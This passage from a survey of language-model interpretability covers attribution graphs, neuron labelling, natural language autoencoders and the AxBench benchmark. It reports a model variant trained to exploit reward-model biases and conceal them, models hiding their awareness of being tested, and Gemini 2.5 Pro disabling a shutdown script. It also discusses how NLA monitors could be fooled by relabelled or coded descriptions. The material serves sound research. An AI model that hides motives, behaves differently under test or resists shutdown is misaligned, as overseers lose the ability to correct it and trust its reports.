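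The features with the largest attributions form the circuit, and ablations then test it. Arora and colleagues, who reused the benchmark built by Marks and colleagues, define the two measures. Faithfulness here means the share of the logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit itself is set to its average value and the rest of the model runs normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, which falls to 0 when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the model without the circuit gives 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

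Feature labels helped in a case where two attributes were perfectly correlated in the training data. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person used the readable labels to find the features in its circuit that concerned gender and ablated them. The classifier then became much better at recognising professions on balanced data. A method that learns directions from contrasting examples could not have made this distinction, because no training example separated gender from profession.

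### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Attribution graphs extend this idea to a single prompt and are meant to show every step between input and output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes the method, which uses a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the SAE that is trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks rather than reconstruct a single activation. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The nodes of the graph are mainly the features that are active on the prompt, and the edges are estimates of how much one node contributes to another.

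Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might simply have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The graph contained these steps:

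1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the words "capital" and "state" activate features that push the model towards naming a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin".

There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

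The researchers then tested the middle step by suppressing the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and turning on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had played no role in the answer, the model should still have answered "Austin". If they had represented something vaguer, such as a general association with the American South, there would be no reason to expect the capital of California in particular.

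This is very close to an interchange intervention on a variable for the state, except that the variable came from the labels in the graph, so nobody had to propose it beforehand.

The method's main limit is that the graph describes a replacement model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The transcoder's features only approximate what the MLP blocks compute, so the researchers add error terms that make up the difference on the prompt being studied. These terms have no labels, so any computation that runs through them stays unexplained. The method also fixes the attention patterns at their values from the original run, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the attention heads moved it. The replacement may also reach the right answer by a route that the original model doesn't take. The Sacramento swap partly addresses this concern because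 the researchers carried it out in the original model, but it is evidence only for the step they changed.

The approximation can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit means replacing several layers at once, which may degrade the predictions further.

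Arora and colleagues avoided the learned replacement by working with neurons. They traced the same kind of city-state-capital question in Llama 3.1 8B and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as going from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the answer. Their method also simplifies the model, but only for calculating gradients, so the model itself runs unaltered.

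Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the attribution graphs, has since moved away from the goal behind them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes that goal as understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and says the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months.

### The return to neurons in late 2026

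If the dictionary is the weak point of the dictionary approach, one response is to label the model's own neurons instead. Neurons are part of the model's computation, and identifying them doesn't require a second network. Researchers had given up on neurons because they looked polysemantic, and superposition seemed to explain this polysemanticity.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to build the original case. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the vision model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and this circuit introduced the idea of superposition. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He also retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping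 its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered coarser concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. If networks used superposition when they ran out of room, the smaller network should have packed unrelated concepts together.

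Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He attributes much of the remaining untidiness to neurons expanding what they detect during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

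The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on judgement, as Cammarata says. It changes with how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. He says that in 2023, about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The two figures are hard to compare because the models, tools and criteria have all changed.

In a companion paper with a more formal design, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts". They first kept the strongest neuron activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 per cent. Neurons look least coherent when they are weakly active, as Shabalin and Piotrowski also found, but this result suggests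 the model mostly doesn't need that activity.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", each a distinct computational role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

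- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text.
- When the researchers ablated a neuron and put back activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73 per cent of the damage that it was possible to repair. This covers only the range in which the neuron is highly active.
- Models used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

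The second test is the most informative. An ordinary simulation score goes up for correctly predicted activations whether or not the model uses them, but this one counts an error only to the extent that it worsens the model's performance. The 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. A label has to be much more exact to distinguish a passage about the Titanic from one about another shipwreck than from one about gardening.

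### Labelling a neuron by what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic start by labelling neurons according to what they contribute to the output as well as what activates them.

The structure of a neuron makes this natural. In most recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

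a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The vector x is the input to the MLP block, and g and u are fixed vectors that belong to the neuron. SiLU stays near zero for strongly negative numbers and grows for positive ones, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines whether a is positive or negative. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is another fixed vector. The neuron can therefore only push the residual stream along w or in the opposite direction, however varied the texts that activate it.

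To describe w in words, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates how a small change at one layer would carry through the rest of the model and alter each token's logit. A neuron whose vector raises the logit for "John" is labelled "John". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens works with single tokens, although many concepts need several, and that its results are noisy in early layers and uninformative in the last ones.

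"John" is a real case, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It adds "John" when the model recalls the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and again when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel. By the usual standard the neuron is polysemantic, since software and scripture have little in common. An automated description of the texts that activate it never mentions the name. Its contribution is nevertheless the same in both cases. (The gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron actually adds "John" by pushing against w.)

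Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than saying that 99 per cent of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron can respond to many unrelated contexts, or add one concept through w and a different one through its opposite, without adding two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented something related to the fact.

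*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the labelled neurons to detect harmful text and to steer the model. The neurons generally detected it better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

### Other models and other texts

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number rose in all four families of models that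 don't use a mixture of experts. Each neuron may well be readable, but people can't follow an explanation that needs 286,000 of them for one token.

The original figure also left out the "shared expert", a block that processes every token, because Tigges and colleagues had not ablated anything in it. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original procedure, rather than 7.8 per cent.

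A more basic objection is that a description that works on familiar text may not help researchers anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that anticipating such behaviour is part of why researchers want to understand models. It proposes tests on gibberish, system prompts, prompts that teach the model a new pattern, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A small average rise in loss offers little reassurance here, because neurons that matter only for rare inputs would hardly affect the average.

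The objection also applies to SAE features. When Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to what the Gemma dictionary was trained on, the share of features that were never active fell from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, so most of the features that had seemed dead were active on different text.

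## The case for free-text descriptions of internal states

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the fixed dictionary of features with ordinary English. A language model takes in an activation and writes a short description of it, which can combine any concepts that can be put into words. Anthropic used the method to examine two Claude models before their release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then published it in May 2026.

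### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study (the target model). The verbaliser turns an activation into text. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation from it.

The researchers ask the verbaliser to describe a vector, using a prompt with a placeholder token where the vector should go. They then replace the placeholder's list of numbers with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser outputs four or five snippets. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned matrix and constant vector convert its final activation into an estimate of the original.

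Training tries to make the average squared error small:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation scaled to length 1, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's output is a series of separate word choices, so it needs reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for a description is

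r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

so a description that leads to a squared error of 0.2 beats one that leads to 0.3.

Neither formula requires readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliante and colleagues begin with a supervised warm start before the main training. They show Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one ends, then train both halves of the NLA on these answers, paired with the matching activations. During reinforcement learning, they also add a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that grows as the verbaliser's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start.

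The usual score for the finished NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than answering with the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8. The score compares lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70 per cent of the statements in a description are true.

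### A source of hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value NLAs mainly for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect the training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

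Someone would have had to ask a supervised tool the right question. Activation oracles, for instance, are language models trained to answer questions about activations. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" hints at a plausible answer that the oracle could guess, whereas an NLA describes activations without such a hint.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem.

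In both cases, the confirmation came from evidence other than the descriptions. In its announcement, Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and corroborating a finding with independent methods before fully trusting it.

### Rewriting a description to change behaviour

The descriptions can also serve as a starting point for steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

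Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then added this direction to the activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering strength, α, was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A more exact test, which replaced the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text, had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

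In a second example, a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token in the system prompt, without naming the desired output, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction, and it always answered with a number. However, the model's preference for even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

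### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the target model has just processed. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens.

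They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were too noisy for the reconstructor to check individual claims reliably. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although it should gradually fall if true claims help reconstruction.

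Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model answer questions using only the descriptions and check each of the descriptions' claims against the source text. All figures are percentages.

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked out of ten | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
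|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79 | 98 | 93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85 | 97 | 83 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86 | 98 | 76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83 | 99 | 76 |

The descriptions were therefore very useful for recognising a text but very unreliable about its contents. A true statement about the model's own processing could lack support in the text, so the last column is not quite an error rate. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose along with FVE during training, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

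Two experiments suggest how mostly false text can still produce good reconstructions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed one specific claim at a time in the Qwen NLA's descriptions. Only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction, though this is a lower bound because the test has low sensitivity. The LessWrong post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes swapping all the names, numbers and quotations in a description for others of the same kind. This lowered FVE by 0.22 on average, against 0.07 for rewriting the topic and style, even though about 90 per cent of the specific claims had no support in the text. The two results are compatible if changing any one detail has little effect but the details together are informative. For example, a description that says "James" where the text says "Mike" is wrong,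 but the reconstructor can still use it to infer that the text contains a man's name.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the problem to the reward. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it, even if the description omits what the activation does in the model.

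Their example is a description with two clauses. The first, "this state fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'", identifies the state, because apologetic vocabulary helps to locate it among all possible activations. The second, "it is the model deciding to soften bad news", characterises the state by making a claim about its role.

Suppose the identifying clause alone gives a squared error of 0.30, and the characterising clause adds nothing. The description then scores the same if the characterising clause is removed or replaced with a false one, such as a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Šekrst and Geld accept that a characterising clause may in practice shift the reconstruction. But if it lowered the error to 0.28, a false clause whose wording moved the vector to the same place would also give 0.28. An intervention could distinguish the true clause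 from the false one. If the state softens bad news, removing it should make the model blunter, which the claim about social class gives no reason to expect.

They apply the same reasoning to the deletion experiment. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment tested only the identifying clauses. The ordering also fits their account, since a related falsehood points closer to the right activation than an unrelated one.

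Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof of a similar point. Let AV be the verbaliser, and let σ be any consistent relabelling of texts, such as exchanging "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever they occur. If the verbaliser applies σ and the reconstructor undoes it, the round trip is unchanged:

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

Every reconstruction score can stay the same even when a person who takes the text at face value would believe the opposite of the truth, so even a high score alone doesn't show that the text is accurate.

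Trained NLAs do not seem to rely on a secret code, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. Dingeto, however, did find private codes in small synthetic experiments, in all five runs with standard training. Descriptions in ordinary English can still be false. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave one NLA a warm start on deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although judges rated only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal one.

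True information can also fail to raise the reward. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly states that it is horizontal. The reconstructor must still choose one direction. If it picks "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 2. Without the description, "right" gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description halves the possibilities without increasing the reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the text to clean up a noisy copy of the activation, and partial information is rewarded. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

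### What the successful edits show

An obvious reply to Šekrst and Geld is that replacing "reward" with "penalty" changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. If the words about a state's role added nothing, the replacement should have had no effect.

Šekrst and Geld accept the result but dispute what it supports. They agree that editing the word changed the reconstruction and that the resulting direction affected the model's choice. But the steering experiment established this, and the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong word that produced the same reconstruction. The direction may also just give the model the content of the edit, much as a prompt stating that even numbers incur a penalty would. The original state could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers, and steering would affect each in the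 same way.

The edits are good evidence that the NLA's reconstructor turns English words into directions that have roughly the corresponding effect on the target model. They are weaker evidence about the verbaliser, because adding a "mouse" direction might produce a mouse whatever the model had been planning. A stricter test would make the same edit where the description mentions no planned rhyme and check that the effect is smaller. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku better supports the verbaliser's description of the couplet, because it found the planned rhyme without an NLA.

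Šekrst and Geld propose making such edits a routine check. A researcher would alter a characterising clause and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour fits the clause. They would also report the two kinds of clause in separate fields and mark untested characterisations as hypotheses.

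### Unspoken evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect the suspicion even when the model doesn't state it. They picked 50 random tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6, ran the NLA on them, and had a grading model look for descriptions that referred to an evaluation. They flagged the whole transcript if they found at least one.

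Anthropic reports that this rule flagged 16 per cent of transcripts in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion in that test. It flagged 26 per cent of transcripts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations with users. Because one hit in 50 descriptions is enough to flag a transcript, a false-alarm rate of one per thousand descriptions would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than this.

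Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards a direction for being tested, and fell when they steered away from it. When they rewrote eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed level on all of them, though several of the differences were within noise.

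Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would also pass all these checks. The steering test looks more specific, because its direction came from comparing a prompt that included a test announcement with one that did not. But in that test the NLA may have been describing the direction the researchers had just added. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the descriptions reflect some internal difference between tests and ordinary use, even when the model does not mention it in its own text.

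The measure can also miss awareness that is plainly there. On a test in which the model has the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote down its suspicions in more transcripts than the measure flagged. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, and even tokens right next to a written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

### An audit with a planted motive

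When researchers train a motive into a model, they know the ground truth, which they don't for evaluation awareness. Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the models that score responses during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught the variant to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it did.

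An AI agent then had to discover why the model behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. SAE features represented individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

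This is the best evidence that NLA descriptions can contain something true about a motive a model conceals, although the agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The NLA's training text contained none of the invented documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained the relevant knowledge. The result also depended on the layer, as descriptions from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the network never mentioned reward models. When the agent could search the pretraining documents, it did well with search alone, and adding the NLA did not improve its results.

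### Comparing descriptions with the transcript

A description is useful to an investigator only if it adds something to the model's input and output, which the investigator can already read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this concern before NLAs existed, and found that on some existing tests, descriptions of activations gave no information beyond the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on the tasks they use to track NLA training.

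Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case where descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) help. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the descriptions contained knowledge that the model had but could not report. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an NLA to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered most of the words that the fine-tuned models had learned to keep secret.

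Descriptions have done much worse on questions about causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help to predict the effect of editing a prompt. In one case, a model misstated the output of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters "max" and "min" were given neutral names. Agents with access to NLA descriptions, activation oracles or SAEs predicted such effects no better than an agent with only the transcript. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but among the edits that did change the behaviour, they explicitly linked the two in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Three of the four researchers behind this result also worked on the original NLA paper.

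Denamganaï found a similar gap with a different test. A language model had to pick a true account of a conversation from among false ones, each with one or two altered claims. On the scoring scale, 0 is the score with mismatched evidence and 100 is a perfect ranking. The language model scored 12 for one target model and about 25 for another when given NLA descriptions, and 92 to 100 when given the transcript. Telling one conversation from another was much easier. In a further test, the target model answered questions with a misleading hint in the prompt. A linear probe on the activation could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

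On a similar hint test, Bazzani and Mossing's scores stopped improving early in training, and they suggest that activations may hold little information about what would have happened under a different prompt. Denamganaï's probe suggests otherwise, at least for the two models in that study, where the activations held this information but the verbaliser left it out. Longer training may not fix this, since Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs got worse at revealing the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer even as reconstruction kept improving.

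They had more success reducing false claims. For the last 50 training steps, they added a reward for claims that a language model could verify against the text and a penalty for those it could refute. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they used the reward and penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The method also works only for claims that can be checked against the text, which excludes most claims about what a state does.

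## The case for judging explanations by their usefulness

The reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder can rise while its descriptions become less accurate, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of four SAE designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. Nobody knows the full set of true features for a real language model.

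Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest testing whether an interpretability method beats simple alternatives on a task that matters, which researchers can do even if they can't settle whether its labels are true. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, they write that they learned little from this. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but seemed unrealistic, and they couldn't say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do.

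### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The programme starts from what Nanda and colleagues call a North Star, a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. The models they are most concerned about don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

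The researchers then start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complex ones only if these fail. In one study, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, came from confusion over two instructions it could not both follow. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied.

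Understanding still has a place in this programme, because a proxy task can test a prediction that follows from an explanation. The clearer prompt was one such test. People who disagree about what would make a label true can still agree on whether the prediction was correct.

### The tasks that sparse autoencoders failed

This view comes largely from a disappointing result, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, published in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards). They expected a classifier restricted to a few SAE features to do better than a linear probe on the raw activations, because it would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe was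 nearly perfect and the SAE classifier did worse. The team stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs at first seemed good at finding spurious correlations and low-quality data, but simple baselines did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in their work in which promising SAE results disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

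A baseline has also weakened one of the best results for feature labels, in which a person used them to remove gender from a classifier of professors and nurses. Marks, who led that work, acknowledged in a discussion of the DeepMind results that deleting gendered words also does well. He still expects labels to help where nobody can collect data that separates two possible mechanisms. For example, a model's answers might reflect what it represents as true or what it predicts people believe, and it can be hard to tell which from the answers. One reply was that the effort spent on interpretability could probably produce the missing data instead.

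Marks also doubts that the jailbreak experiment reveals much about SAEs. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better classifier, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. Nanda replied that several failed tasks and the known faults of SAEs had changed his mind, and that such a large gap did suggest the SAEs had missed the right concept.

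Another participant argued that a feature might represent the model's own notion of harm, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. The feature would then do worse on the benchmark than a probe trained on its categories, but might better predict when the model refuses. Failure on a task defined by human categories is therefore weak evidence about which concepts the model uses.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on a much wider range of concepts. It took 500 labels per layer from a public collection of SAE features, covering two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. It used each label as a target for every method in two tasks.

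In the detection task, a method has to recognise passages that contain the concept. Some of the other passages are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that the method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering task, a method has to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

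score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. In an example from *Steering LLMs?*, the researchers amplified an "alcohol" feature and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives a harmonic mean of 3 / (½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5.

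The table gives average scores from AxBench. "Difference in means" is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
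| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the given label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAE features did poorly on both tasks. When Wu and colleagues used training examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly, but steering did not improve. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods, so a direction that is good for recognising a concept can be bad for producing it.

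The detection scores need some caution. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so much of the task requires no access to the model's activations. The comparison also disadvantaged SAEs. The other methods learned from examples of the concept described by the label, or received that concept in a prompt, while an SAE feature had a fixed direction. A wrong label therefore lowered only the SAE's score. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the result.

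### The reply in 2026

In May 2026, Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen replied to AxBench with *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the feature was active, and looked for a tag that this share could predict. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

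Steering with these labels came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, although prompting still did better. Checking output effects made only a modest difference, so labels based on activating text alone often predicted a feature's effects well.

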